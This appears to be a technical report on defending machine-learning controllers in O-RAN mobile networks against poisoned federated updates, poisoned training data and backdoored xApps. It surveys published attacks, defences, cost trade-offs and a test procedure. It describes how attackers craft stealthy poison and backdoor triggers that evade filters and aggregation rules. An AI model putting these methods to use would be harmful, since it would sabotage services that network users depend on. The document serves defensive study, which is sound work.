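Krum compares whole updates. It assumes that at most *f* of the *n* clients are malicious, and scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours (two in this example). The honest updates score 0.04, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.06, and the attacker's update scores about 442. Krum uses the update with the lowest score, (1.0, 2.0), and discards the rest.

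Each rule tolerates only a limited number of attackers. The median fails when half the clients are malicious. This trimmed mean withstands one attacker but not two, since it drops only one value at each end. Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, so with five clients it tolerates one attacker. More elaborate defences often depend on an honest majority too. *FedNIA* (2025), for instance, assumes that most clients are honest and notes that this assumption fails when exactly half are malicious.

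### Updates that stay within honest variation

An attacker can bias the trimmed mean without sending extreme values. If the attacker in the example sends (1.2, 1.8), exactly what one honest client sent, the trimmed mean is still (1.10, 1.97), and no check could single out the false update by its size. An error of 0.05 in one round is small, but the attacker can push the result in the same direction every round.

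Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on a sleep loop. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), they simulated a large cell and 20 small ones with 3 to 11 phones each. Every small cell trained a model to choose between staying on, sleeping and sleeping deeply. The training rewarded throughput and penalised lost packets and energy use, and the large cell averaged the updates. Three of the 20 small cells (15%) were malicious, and the researchers compared three attacks:

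- **Poisoned data:** The malicious cells changed about 5% of their training records so that good decisions looked bad.
- **Imitation updates:** A generator produced false parameters that resembled genuine ones but carried no useful information.
- **Reversed training:** The malicious cells trained their models to make the worst choices while keeping the parameters close to those of the shared model.

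The server could use Krum or detect updates that an autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Alternatively, each cell could check the shared model before learning from it. The table gives throughput, where "normal" is the level without an attack.

| Attack | Loss with no defence | With Krum | With the autoencoder | With a check at each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 10.2% | At least 95% of normal | Almost normal | At least 95% of normal |
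| Imitation updates | 36.5% | Little better than no defence | 29.9% better than no defence | 95.3% of normal |
| Reversed training | 69.3% | At most 74.6% of normal | 81.2% of normal | Almost normal |

The defences against poisoned data still worked with five malicious cells instead of three. Reversed training also cut energy efficiency by 79.5%, so the attack harmed users without saving the operator electricity. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the two stronger attacks, 34% and 77%.

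These results probably understate what Krum can do. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, their version compares only how far each cell's parameters moved from the previous shared model, not in which direction. A harmful update of normal length would therefore look ordinary. Standard Krum also accounts for direction, though an attacker whose updates stay close enough to honest ones could still evade it. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* warns that attackers can design updates against robust aggregation rules, and *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on such rules by malicious clients that do not collude.

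The check at each cell worked best. The cell keeps its own model alongside a copy of the shared one and compares their choices on its own data. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the cell stops learning from the shared model. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often any attack can make an honest cell choose the wrong sleep mode:

limit = *Θ* / *E*

*Θ* is the difference the cell allows, and *E* is the average of the smallest differences that would change its choice. The proof assumes that each cell has enough data to learn the right choices alone, but a cell with that much data has little need for federated learning. Newly built cells need it most and are least able to check it. The check also does not identify the malicious cells, as the autoencoder can. Neither of the two stronger attacks was designed to defeat the check.

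Some networks have no server, so each device combines updates from its neighbours. In a simulated vehicle network, *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reversed the training labels at the 70 devices that had performed best on their own. Average accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing, and the errors spread over several hops to devices the attacker had not tampered with. This is close to a worst case, because a real attacker might not know which devices perform best.

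### Honest devices with unusual data

The client that sent (10, −10) could instead be honest, such as a cell beside a stadium, where load rises from almost nothing to full capacity within minutes. The server would receive the same five updates, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum would produce the same results as before and largely discard the stadium's update. The shared model would then learn little about match nights, when a wrong sleep decision would affect the most people.

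Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by plotting the updates of their 20 cells. When all the cells had the same traffic and number of phones, the honest updates clustered tightly and the three malicious ones were far from them. When the cells differed, as they do in a real network, the honest updates spread out and the malicious ones were hard to distinguish. A defence that removes outliers can then remove honest cells and keep malicious ones. Perin, Rossi and colleagues likewise consider poisoning especially hard to detect when data comes from many sources of varying quality, in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026). They suggest weighting updates by each device's reliability and uncertainty, but do not test this.

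An operator could compare stadium cells only with other stadium cells. In a similar method for spectrum sensing, two radios are expected to agree only if they are at similar distances from the licence holder. However, smaller groups are easier to take over. Three malicious cells are 15% of a network of 20, but they could be a majority in one group if the operator divides the network into four groups of five.

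### Adding updates over the air

Sending every update separately takes a lot of radio capacity. Over-the-air computation avoids this by having all the devices transmit at once on the same frequency, each with a signal strength that represents its value. The waves add together, so the server receives the total directly. Fifty devices can then use the same radio resources as one.

The server also does not receive the individual updates. In the five-client example, it would receive only the total for the first parameter, 14.2. Five honest clients sending 2.84 each would produce the same total. The server cannot find a median or drop an extreme value from a total. *BEV-SGD* (2021) pointed out that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum therefore cannot be applied to over-the-air learning in their usual form. However, hiding the individual updates stops the server from working out private details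 about a device's data. Encryption methods that reveal only the total create the same conflict between privacy and inspection.

A compromise is to assign devices to groups at random and give each group its own time slot, as Sifaou and Li (2022) do in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*. The server receives one total per group and applies a robust rule to those totals. With 50 devices in ten groups of five, this takes ten slots instead of 50. But one malicious device can corrupt its group's total, so five attackers in different groups, or 10% of the devices, could corrupt half the totals.

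Better grouping can reduce this weakness. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, track each device's reputation and use it to set the device's group and weight, so that fewer honest updates share a total with a malicious one. They report that, with a small number of groups, training under attack performed nearly as well as training without an attack. Like other reputation methods, theirs is vulnerable to an attacker that behaves well until the server trusts it.

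*Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas, 2025) describes a way for the server to recover the distribution of values without learning which device sent each one. The method divides the possible values into 256 levels and gives each level its own radio resource, such as a frequency. Each device transmits on the resource that matches its value, and the server uses the signal strength on each resource to estimate roughly how many devices chose it. The server can then take a median or remove suspicious peaks.

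In simulations with 10,000 devices, the error of a simple total grew with the share of attackers. Using the median reduced the error but did not stop it growing, while a method that also removed isolated peaks kept it roughly stable. However, all the attackers sent the same false value, which creates an obvious peak. Attackers who spread their values over several levels would be harder to find. The researchers also note that attackers who transmit at higher power could do more damage.

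The method also suits large networks better than small ones. It uses 256 radio resources for each parameter, far fewer than 10,000 separate transmissions would need. The 20 cells in the sleep experiment would need only 20 resources if they transmitted separately, and the server could then inspect every update.

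## Keeping poisoned samples out of training data

An operator that trains on its own archive can inspect every record before training, unlike a server that receives only model updates. But a record can look ordinary and still teach the model to make errors, so the operator also has to consider how training on it would change the model.

### A problem with two levels

An attacker who poisons training data does not have to touch the model. The attacker picks some records, the operator trains on them along with the honest ones, and the attack succeeds only if the finished model misbehaves as intended. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, express this as one optimisation problem inside another:

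maximise *A*(*ŵ*) over the choice of *P*, where *ŵ* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*)

- *D* is the set of honest records.
- *P* is the set of false records, chosen from those the attacker is able to insert.
- *w* stands for the model's parameters, and *ŵ* for their values after training.
- *L* is the training error, which the operator minimises.
- *A* is the attacker's gain, such as the number of busy cells the trained model would switch off.

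The operator can intervene at either level. Checking incoming records limits the attacker's choice of *P*. Using a different training method changes *L*, and therefore the effect of any false records that pass the checks.

The best possible *P* is usually too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it. The approximation still requires the training data and the model, though a crude attack may not need either.

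### What the attacker changes

An insider who relabels busy evenings in the sleep loop's archive does not change the recorded loads, so the operator can detect the relabeling by recalculating the labels from those loads.

Recalculating the labels does not help if the attacker falsifies the loads, which are the model's input features, because the operator's own program then computes a wrong label from wrong data. A dishonest cell can falsify loads in its normal reports.

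An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to the features of some rows and setting their labels to the desired answer. The other rows stay the same, so the model's accuracy on ordinary data hardly changes. The trigger can be physical, like the amplifier distortion described earlier.

A loop that keeps retraining is also vulnerable to manipulated feedback, such as the overstated throughput described earlier. Mayhoub and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate such readings with botnets of compromised phones.

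The rule for choosing new training records can make poisoning easier. Traffic patterns change over time (drift), so some systems retrain on the records that differ most from older ones. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies an attack on malware detectors that choose training data this way. Because the defender looks for unusual samples, the attacker's most unusual samples enter the training set, with correct labels.

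Drift alarms are also a poor way to find poisoned samples. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of learning on Internet of Things (IoT) networks, the alarms never coincided with samples with flipped labels and coincided with injected noise in only a few tests.

### Poisoning an average

The simplest load model is an average of past reports. Suppose a cell's true mean load between 11 p.m. and midnight is 22%, and the cell sleeps in that hour if the estimate is below 20%. A month of 15-minute reports gives 120 values for the hour. If false reports of *v* replace a share *p* of the honest ones at random, the estimate becomes:

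(1 − *p*) × 22 + *p* × *v*

It falls below 20 when *p* is greater than 2 / (22 − *v*).

An attacker who reports zeros needs just over 9% of the values, or 11 of the 120. In an archive of 70 cells, those 11 values are about one row in 18,000, so the poisoned share of a whole archive is a poor measure of the danger to one cell.

If the operator rejects every value below 15%, the attacker can report exactly 15%. The attack still works, but it takes nearly 29% of the values, or 35 of them, three times as many as without the check.

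A median would help in some cases. The table gives the share of false reports needed to put the cell to sleep.

| False value | Average | Median, if honest reports are all close to 22% | Median, if honest reports are spread evenly from 16% to 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | About 50% | 25% |
| 15% | 29% | About 50% | 25% |
| 19% | 67% | About 50% | 25% |

When the honest reports are spread out, a third of them are already below 20%. The attacker can then bring the share of reports below 20% up to half by falsifying a quarter of all reports. Whether the median falls below 20% depends on how many reports are below 20%, not on how far below they are, so false reports of zero do no more damage than false reports of 19%. For the same reason, the median is slightly weaker than the average against false reports of 15%, and much weaker against false reports of 19%.

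Computing an average or a median is a simple case of training. The average is the number that minimizes total squared error, while the median minimizes total absolute error, so switching from one to the other changes *L* in the two-level problem.

### A backdoor in a bought xApp

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) built MalO-RAN, a framework for testing backdoors in an xApp that divides a base station's 50 resource blocks among three slices. The xApp used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward depended on the share of requested capacity that users received. The training data contained about 35.5 million observations from 73 hours of operation on Colosseum, a large network emulator.

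Lacava and colleagues compared two existing backdoor attacks, assuming that the attacker was the supplier that trained the xApp and could falsify both the measurements and the rewards. The backdoor was meant to give the mobile broadband slice only three resource blocks whenever the trigger appeared. TrojDRL changes rewards by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets adjusts its changes after each training episode. The table shows how often the trigger produced the action the attacker wanted.

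| Share of observations poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 90–91% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 91–92% | Under 1% |
| 25% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

Lacava and colleagues could not determine why SleeperNets failed at 25%. One of their explanations is that the model learned to choose three blocks with or without the trigger. An operator would probably notice such poor performance and refuse to deploy the xApp.

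One version of the trigger used impossible values, such as a throughput of −2 Mbps. Another used 19 connected phones and a power headroom (a phone's report of its spare transmission power) of 15, both within the normal range. Both versions worked equally well. A range check would stop the first but not the second. A check against past data would have caught both, because the data set had no samples with 19 phones and every headroom value was either 0 or 31. In a live network, though, a cell will sometimes have 19 phones.

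The researchers then ran a poisoned xApp on a live network in Colosseum with one phone. When the trigger appeared, the phone's slice dropped from about 30 resource blocks to three, and its throughput fell by 87% on average. The attacker still had to deliver the trigger by tampering with E2 or the near-real-time RIC's database, so encryption and write permissions still help against a backdoored model.

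Cleaning the operator's own archive would not have prevented this attack, because the supplier trained the model. Lacava and colleagues did not evaluate a weaker attacker who can change only the data. They consider that case less likely in O-RAN, which requires offline training before deployment and limits online training to fine-tuning.

Limits on rewards would stop some backdoors, but only if the supplier applied them during training. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier attacks rely on rewards far outside the natural range and fail once training enforces proper limits. It also presents a new kind of attack that works within those limits.

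### Poisoned intrusion detectors

Much of the evidence from network traffic concerns intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) retrained four kinds of model on poisoned versions of three data sets, each with 1 to 2.2 million records. They flipped labels, inserted extreme values, added artificial outliers, and altered malicious records to resemble harmless ones.

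Flipped labels did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, were more robust. Wulnye and colleagues do not report what share of the records they poisoned, so an operator cannot use their results to determine how many false labels a model can tolerate.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested a detector that keeps learning about new attacks. To stop it from forgetting old ones, they stored a small set of past records, called a replay buffer, and mixed it into every update. Anyone who alters the buffer can therefore influence every later update.

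Flipping labels in the buffer reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53% at a "budget" of 1%. That budget appears to be the size of the buffer, so the result does not show that 1% of false labels is enough. A drop this large would be obvious in any test on honest data. A backdoor in the buffer was much harder to notice, because overall accuracy stayed above 97% while 95% to 100% of attacks with a particular timing pattern got through.

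*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, was enough to plant effective backdoors. Timing features, such as the total time between packets, made the most reliable triggers. In the archive of Reiss and colleagues, the same share would be two rows, which might be too few for a model to learn from.

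### Poison that resembles honest data

Predicting a cell's load is a regression problem, because the output is a number rather than a category. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that earlier tests of regression defences were too easy, because the attackers tried only to do as much damage as possible. Their own attacker also tries to stay hidden, and maximises:

*α* × (damage to the model) − (1 − *α*) × (risk of detection)

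When *α* is 1, the attacker cares only about damage. When it is 0.1, staying hidden matters most.

The experiments used linear regression and small neural networks, with 0% to 45% of the training data poisoned. The four data sets covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, and none came from a wireless network. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence.

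Hidden attacks did less damage to an undefended model than unrestricted attacks did. But when the attacker prioritised staying hidden, predictions were worse with most defences than with none.

### Vetted sources

An operator can start by accepting training records only from authenticated sources and limiting how much each source contributes, for example by capping each customer account at 1% of a cell's throughput records. Such a limit does not work for cell load, because only the base station counts its own resource blocks.

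Vetting fails when an approved source deliberately sends false data or an intruder takes it over. Having many sources can also protect less than expected. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that many devices come from a few suppliers and have the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise many with little extra effort. That makes the 29% share of false reports in the cell-sleep example more plausible than it first appears.

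New sources also need to be checked. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) describes an attack that adds fake base stations to federated training, and argues that this is far more feasible than compromising real ones.

### A trusted reference set

A trusted reference set is a small collection of records that the operator has good reason to trust, such as measurements from a test cell it controls or loads it has compared with traffic in the core network. The operator can test each new model on this set before deployment, or use the set to find suspicious training records. A method called DUTI finds them by looking for the records that most affect the model's error on the trusted set.

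DUTI generally performed well in tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, with a trusted set about 3% the size of the training set. It did poorly on house prices, where the trusted set had only eight records.

For the sleep archive, 3% would be about 6,000 rows, or less than one day per cell. That is too little to cover both weekdays and weekends, or events such as a match night at a stadium. The set also goes out of date as traffic changes. A test on it will probably miss a backdoor, as ordinary accuracy tests do.

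### Removing outliers

Filters remove the records that least fit the rest of the data. TRIM repeatedly trains a model on only the records with the smallest errors. SEVER flags records that would pull the model strongly in an unusual direction.

Removing the largest errors can help the attacker. In the cell-sleep example, suppose the honest reports are spread evenly from 16% to 28%, and a fifth of all reports are false values of 15%. The average is 20.6%, so the cell stays on. The false reports are 5.6 points from this average, while the busiest honest ones are up to 7.4 points away. A filter that removes the worst-fitting tenth of the reports removes only the busiest honest ones. The average then drops to 19.9%, and the cell goes to sleep.

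Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar weakness in TRIM. In an artificial example, it began to miss false records when they reached about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of false records. They think the false records had shifted the model so far that the genuine ones fitted it worse than the false ones did.

The main tests also put the filters at a disadvantage. Because the researchers tested up to 45% poison, they set the filters to reject 40% of the records. At lower levels of poisoning, this setting discards many clean records, which may explain some of the harm. A real operator would not know the right percentage to reject either.

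Their own method, BayesClean, does not need that percentage. It rejects records that are far from the model's prediction, but allows a larger distance when the prediction is uncertain. It outperformed most of the other methods when more than 20% to 30% of the data was false, though defending neural networks remained difficult.

Like the rules for combining model updates, filters have trouble with traffic that is rare but real. If a stadium holds two matches in a month and each fills the nearby cell for four hours, those hours produce 32 of the cell's 2,880 records, or 1.1%. A filter that removes the most unusual 2% could delete all of them, and the model would then not learn to keep the cell on during a match.

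An attacker could also add 32 false records with match-night loads and labels indicating that the cell could have slept. Half of the model's training data on match nights would then be wrong. No filter based on rarity could separate the false records from the real ones, because their loads are the same. The operator would need other evidence, such as the fixture list, the core network's traffic records or recalculated labels.

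### Robust losses

An operator can limit a record's influence on the model without deleting the record by changing how training measures error. With squared error, a record twice as far from the prediction has twice the influence. The Huber loss, a compromise between the average and the median, works the same way for small errors but caps the influence once an error passes a set size.

This protects against a few extreme values, such as the 11 reports of zero. It does little against many small errors in the same direction, because each error's influence stays below the limit. In the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the Huber loss did poorly on every data set except the one on appliance energy use, even when the attacker made no attempt to hide.

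A robust loss also lowers the weight of genuine but unusual samples, such as a full cell on a match night. The operator can reduce this problem by adding the event calendar to the model's inputs, so that the model can predict the high load, but the calendar then needs protection too.

### Screening for backdoors

Since ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger directly:

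1. They train a reference model on a small trusted set to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour.
2. In each model, they change one feature at a time and look for the smallest change that makes most attack traffic pass as harmless.
3. They compare the results and rank the features by how differently the two models respond.
4. They then either remove training records that match the suspected trigger and retrain, or disable the neurons that respond to it and fine-tune the model on clean data.

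The comparison matters because honest models are also sensitive to some features. In one test, searching the suspect model alone ranked the poisoned feature 21st, while comparing the two models ranked it first. In the three cases described in detail, the comparison ranked the poisoned feature first twice and second once. Because the search changes one feature at a time, a trigger spread over several features may be harder to find.

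An operator may receive an xApp as a finished program, without its training data or access to its neurons. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) clean the xApp's inputs instead. They first run the xApp in a trusted environment and record how its KPMs normally vary together. In operation, they remove any part of the input that does not fit this pattern.

Suppose two KPMs are always equal after scaling. A normal reading might be (3, 3). If a trigger adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, the reading becomes (4, 2). The defence moves it to the closest point with equal values, (3, 3), which removes the trigger completely. If the trigger adds 1 to both, the reading becomes (4, 4), which looks normal and passes unchanged.

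Uddin and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks on data from Colosseum, using eight KPMs over 20 time steps. When the triggers lay outside normal variation, the defence restored all the lost performance. When they resembled normal variation, it restored all the lost performance for one attack but at most 22% for the other three. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) likewise describes triggers that occur in natural data as the more serious threat.

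An autoencoder trained on clean data did much better against the triggers that resembled normal variation, restoring 94% to 100% of the performance. It can learn more complicated relationships between KPMs. However, none of the triggers was designed to evade it, so these results do not cover an adaptive attacker.

The trusted recordings also have to be clean. When Uddin and colleagues mixed 10% poisoned data into them, recovery for one attack fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

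### Versioned data and rollback

Some poisoned samples will get through, so the operator should be able to undo the damage. This requires keeping a dated copy of each training set, its labels and the resulting model, along with the provenance records described earlier. If a cell is compromised, the operator can use those records to find the models trained on its reports, then remove the reports and retrain. An earlier model can be used in the meantime.

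Saved model versions also help find when a fault began. If the latest of 64 weekly models switches off a busy cell and the first did not, testing the model halfway between them shows which half to search. Repeating this finds the first faulty model in about six tests, provided the fault persists once it appears. The method requires an input that reveals the fault, so it cannot locate a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

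Rollback fails if the poisoning began before the oldest saved model. Slow poisoning, which the O-RAN ALLIANCE considers very hard to detect, makes this more likely. A system with a replay buffer has to restore the buffer too, or the next update will reintroduce the false records. Rollback also discards what the system has since learned about real changes, such as a new housing estate.

### The energy cost of mitigation

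Defences that train extra models use extra electricity, which matters when the model being protected is meant to save electricity. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this extra use for Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by voting.

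Each false record can corrupt only one model and so change only one vote. If 12 of 15 models vote to keep a cell on, an attacker has to corrupt at least five of them to reverse the result. But five false records in different parts of the training data might be enough, so with only 15 parts the guarantee is weak.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, rather than network data. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80% as the poisoned share rose from 5% to 40%. The attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% when 40% was poisoned.

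Splitting the data into 500 parts instead of 15 used over 200 Wh more energy, an increase of more than 10%. It also reduced accuracy to about 50%, because each model had so little training data. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, since the method processes false records the same way as genuine ones.

Losada and colleagues did not measure the energy needed to train a single undefended model, so their experiment shows how much more energy a stronger setting uses, but not how much the defence itself adds. The sleep model is a small network that takes a few numbers as input, so its energy use would also differ. As a rough comparison, if switching off a cell saves 200 W, one cell has to sleep for an hour to save 200 Wh. Using that much energy would matter little for a model retrained once a month for 70 cells, but it would add up if the operator retrained a separate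 model for every cell each night.

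## Responding to suspect data and testing the protection

When a detector flags a load report, the controller must still decide whether to keep the cell on. Most alarms may be false, as in the earlier calculation for 500 cells, so the response must do little harm when the report is genuine. It must also be hard to abuse, because an attacker who can trigger alarms can choose when the network responds.

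### Six responses and how an attacker could abuse them

The table uses examples from the sleep loop.

| Response | Harm if the report was genuine | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the report | The model decides with a gap in its data | Make an honest cell's reports look suspicious, so that the controller loses the evidence that the cell is busy |
| Substitute an estimate, such as the cell's usual load at that hour | The estimate misses unusual events, such as a match night | Set off the alarm during such an event, or poison the records behind the estimate |
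| Hold the last decision | A cell that was rightly asleep stays asleep while traffic grows | Set off alarms at 5 a.m. and keep them going into the rush hour |
| Switch to a rule-based controller | The network loses the model's savings | Force the switch, then deceive the simpler rule |
| Limit how far one decision may change the network | The network adapts more slowly to a real change | Stay within the limit and repeat the attack |
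| Isolate the source | The controller loses sight of a healthy cell | Send wild values in that cell's name |

Dropping a report is safe only if the software handles the missing value properly. If the software replaces missing values in the sleep model's input with zero, dropping a genuine report of 92% has the same effect as accepting a false report of 0%. An attacker may be able to get a genuine report dropped without tampering with it. Detectors like MARRS compare each cell with the others, so several malicious cells could adjust their own figures until an honest cell looked anomalous.

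An estimate is safer if it comes from a source the attacker does not control, such as the core network's count of traffic to the cell. A held decision needs a time limit, after which the controller wakes the cell.

A rule-based controller is a poor fallback if it reads the same false reports as the model. Keeping every capacity cell on, or following a fixed timetable, avoids this problem. The operator must also decide when the model may take over again. If the rule is one hour without an alarm, an attacker can keep the model out of service indefinitely by triggering about one alarm an hour.

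Limiting how quickly the controller can change the network helps even when no detector raises an alarm. If the controller may switch off at most ten of 500 capacity cells every 15 minutes, an attacker sending false reports would need about 12 hours to shut them all down, which gives staff time to notice. The limit should apply only to switching cells off, because cells in a crowded district must be switched back on immediately. If it also covered switching cells on, an attacker could use up the allowance on idle cells and delay switching on the ones that are needed.

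Isolation can do the most damage when it is wrong. Instead of cutting a cell's connection, the controller can often stop using the cell's reports while still sending it commands. A base station can also ignore a phone's doubtful readings without disconnecting the phone, whose owner may need to make an emergency call. A longer block should require a second source of evidence and a person's approval, especially in a shared network, where one operator could gain customers by getting a rival's cell isolated.

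However the controller responds to a suspect report, it should keep a copy outside the training archive. Investigators may need it, and the operator can add it to the archive later if it proves genuine.

Equipment can also flag its own doubtful measurements. In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE added a feature called PM-SUSPECT-REPORTING to its management specification for radio units, and the name suggests that it does this. Flagging would help when equipment is faulty, but an intruder who falsifies a measurement would leave it unflagged.

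### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of falling back

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged report is false. If the controller acts on the report, it risks a harm *H*, so the expected cost is *pH*. If it falls back, it wastes an amount *W* whenever the report was true, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. The two are equal when:

*p* = *W* / (*H* + *W*)

Above this break-even probability, falling back is cheaper. The formula assumes that falling back does no harm when the report is false.

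Suppose a base station reports 12% load and the detector flags the report. The operator can act on the report and switch the cell off for 15 minutes, or fall back and leave it on. Leaving it on draws an extra 200 W, which over 15 minutes is 0.05 kWh and costs one cent at €0.20 per kWh. If the report is false and the cell is switched off, 60 people get poor service for 15 minutes, which the operator values at five cents each, or €3. Falling back is therefore cheaper on average if the probability that the report is false exceeds 0.01 / 3.01, or about 0.33%.

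The next table applies this to the shares of correct alarms calculated earlier for three false-alarm rates.

| Share of alarms that are correct | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of falling back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 cents | 1.0 cent | Act on the report |
| 1% | 3 cents | 0.99 cents | Fall back |
| 9% | 27 cents | 0.91 cents | Fall back |

Leaving a cell on for 15 minutes uses so little extra energy that it is worth acting on a detector's alarms here even if 99 out of 100 are false, though not if 999 out of 1,000 are.

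The right response also depends on whether the suspect report shows high or low load. Suppose a cell reports 90% load at 3 a.m. and the detector flags it. Acting on the report keeps the cell on, which wastes at most one cent. Substituting the usual load for that hour would switch the cell off, which costs €3 if the report was true. The break-even probability is now 99.7%, so the controller should act on the report unless it is almost certainly false. In both cases, leaving the cell on is usually cheaper.

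With other models, falling back does more harm. Suppose that users of a traffic-steering xApp lose 20% of their throughput when it acts on a false report, and 5% under a simple rule (connect each phone to the strongest cell) whether the report is true or not. If the report is false with probability *p*, acting on it loses 20*p*% of throughput on average, so falling back is better only when *p* is above 25%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time would justify keeping a cell awake, but not turning off this xApp.

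These calculations treat *p* as fixed, but an attacker can lower it by setting off alarms on genuine reports. Keeping one cell awake for eight hours a night wastes 32 cents. For 500 cells, that is €160 a night, or about €58,000 a year. Each response is still right when judged on its own, so the operator has to track the total cost of its responses and investigate when it rises. The price of five cents per person also leaves out the harm to anyone who cannot make an emergency call, which is a good reason never to let the model switch off coverage cells.

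### A test procedure

The test has to cover the detector, the response and the model together, since an attacker will face all three.

1. Fix the attacker's position and knowledge in writing before the test. For example, the attacker might control the cells at one site, know the detector's design and training data, and have no access to other sites' live readings or the RIC's database. Otherwise a supplier can look at the results first and then describe the attacker its product happened to stop.
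2. Split the data by time and by site. Load changes little in 15 minutes, so a random split that puts the 6:00 reading in the training set and the 6:15 reading in the test set gives the detector almost the same data twice. With two months of data from 24 sites, the operator could train on three weeks at 18 sites, set the alarm threshold on the fourth week, and test on the second month at all 24. The six new sites indicate how the detector would do where it has no history.
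3. Include an adaptive attacker with two separate goals: to do the most harm without an alarm, and to do the most harm by provoking alarms. The attack should do more damage than random changes of the same size, and it should almost always succeed when its size is unlimited. If it doesn't, the attack is probably at fault, as the standard attacks on neural receivers were.
4. Measure service as well as detection, with and without the attack, and with and without the defence.
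5. Measure delay at full load, with every check switched on, and record the slowest decisions as well as the average. A loop that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so a check that is late 0.1% of the time is late 864 times. The test should also flood the detector with messages. If the controller uses unchecked reports when time runs out, flooding lets false reports through, and if it falls back, flooding forces the fallback.
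6. Separate attacks from faults and ordinary drift by running cases with no attacker, such as a broken antenna, a wrong unit after a software update, or a new housing estate. Count how often the system treats each one as an attack. A fault needs an engineer, drift needs retraining and an attack needs quarantine. If the operator mistakes drift for an attack, the model goes out of date, and if it mistakes an attack for drift, it retrains the model on false data.

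The fourth step might give these invented results, in minutes of poor service per day:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 10 | 60 |
| With the defence | 12 | 25 |

The defence saves 35 minutes on a day with an attack and adds two minutes on every other day. It therefore reduces the total only if attacks happen on more than about 5% of days, a trade-off that a detection rate alone would not have shown. An operator might still want the defence to guard against a rare but much longer outage.

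ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes other techniques that suit this work. Fuzzing feeds a system large numbers of altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. For example, if every reported load for a cell rises by five points and nothing else changes, the sleep model should not become more likely to switch that cell off. This test needs no labelled attacks. Differential testing gives the same inputs to two systems, such as last month's model and this month's, and examines the cases where their outputs differ.

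### How much a passed test proves

If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the operator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. In general, the limit after *n* failed attacks is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to false alarms. To confirm a rate below 0.01%, the operator needs about 30,000 genuine reports without a false alarm, and more in practice, because reports from one cell a second apart are not independent.

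The rule also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker looks for an attack that works rather than picking one at random. A pass therefore means that an attacker with the position, knowledge and effort used in the test did not get past the protection. It is not evidence about attackers in other positions, such as a malicious xApp when the test covered only dishonest cells. One successful attack is more conclusive than 300 failed ones because it proves that the tested system has a weakness.

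A pass also applies only to the version tested. A model that retrains every night has a new version each day, so the operator needs to run a short automatic test on each one, and the full procedure whenever the model's design, the detector or the response changes.

### O-RAN's requirements and its missing poisoning test

In 2024, the O-RAN ALLIANCE added 39 AI threats to its catalogue and wrote its first AI requirements in response. Its March 2025 summary of mandatory requirements had eight entries under AI/ML security, including "data poisoning prevention" and the secure sourcing, sanitisation and transformation of data. By February 2026, the list had grown to 14 entries, with additions including distillation, retraining, combinations of models and explainable models.

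These entries are headings, and the detailed rules are in the security requirements specification. The ETSI edition of June 2025 has no clause on AI/ML because it republishes a version from before the ALLIANCE added these requirements. A buyer's contract that cites only that edition would leave out the AI requirements.

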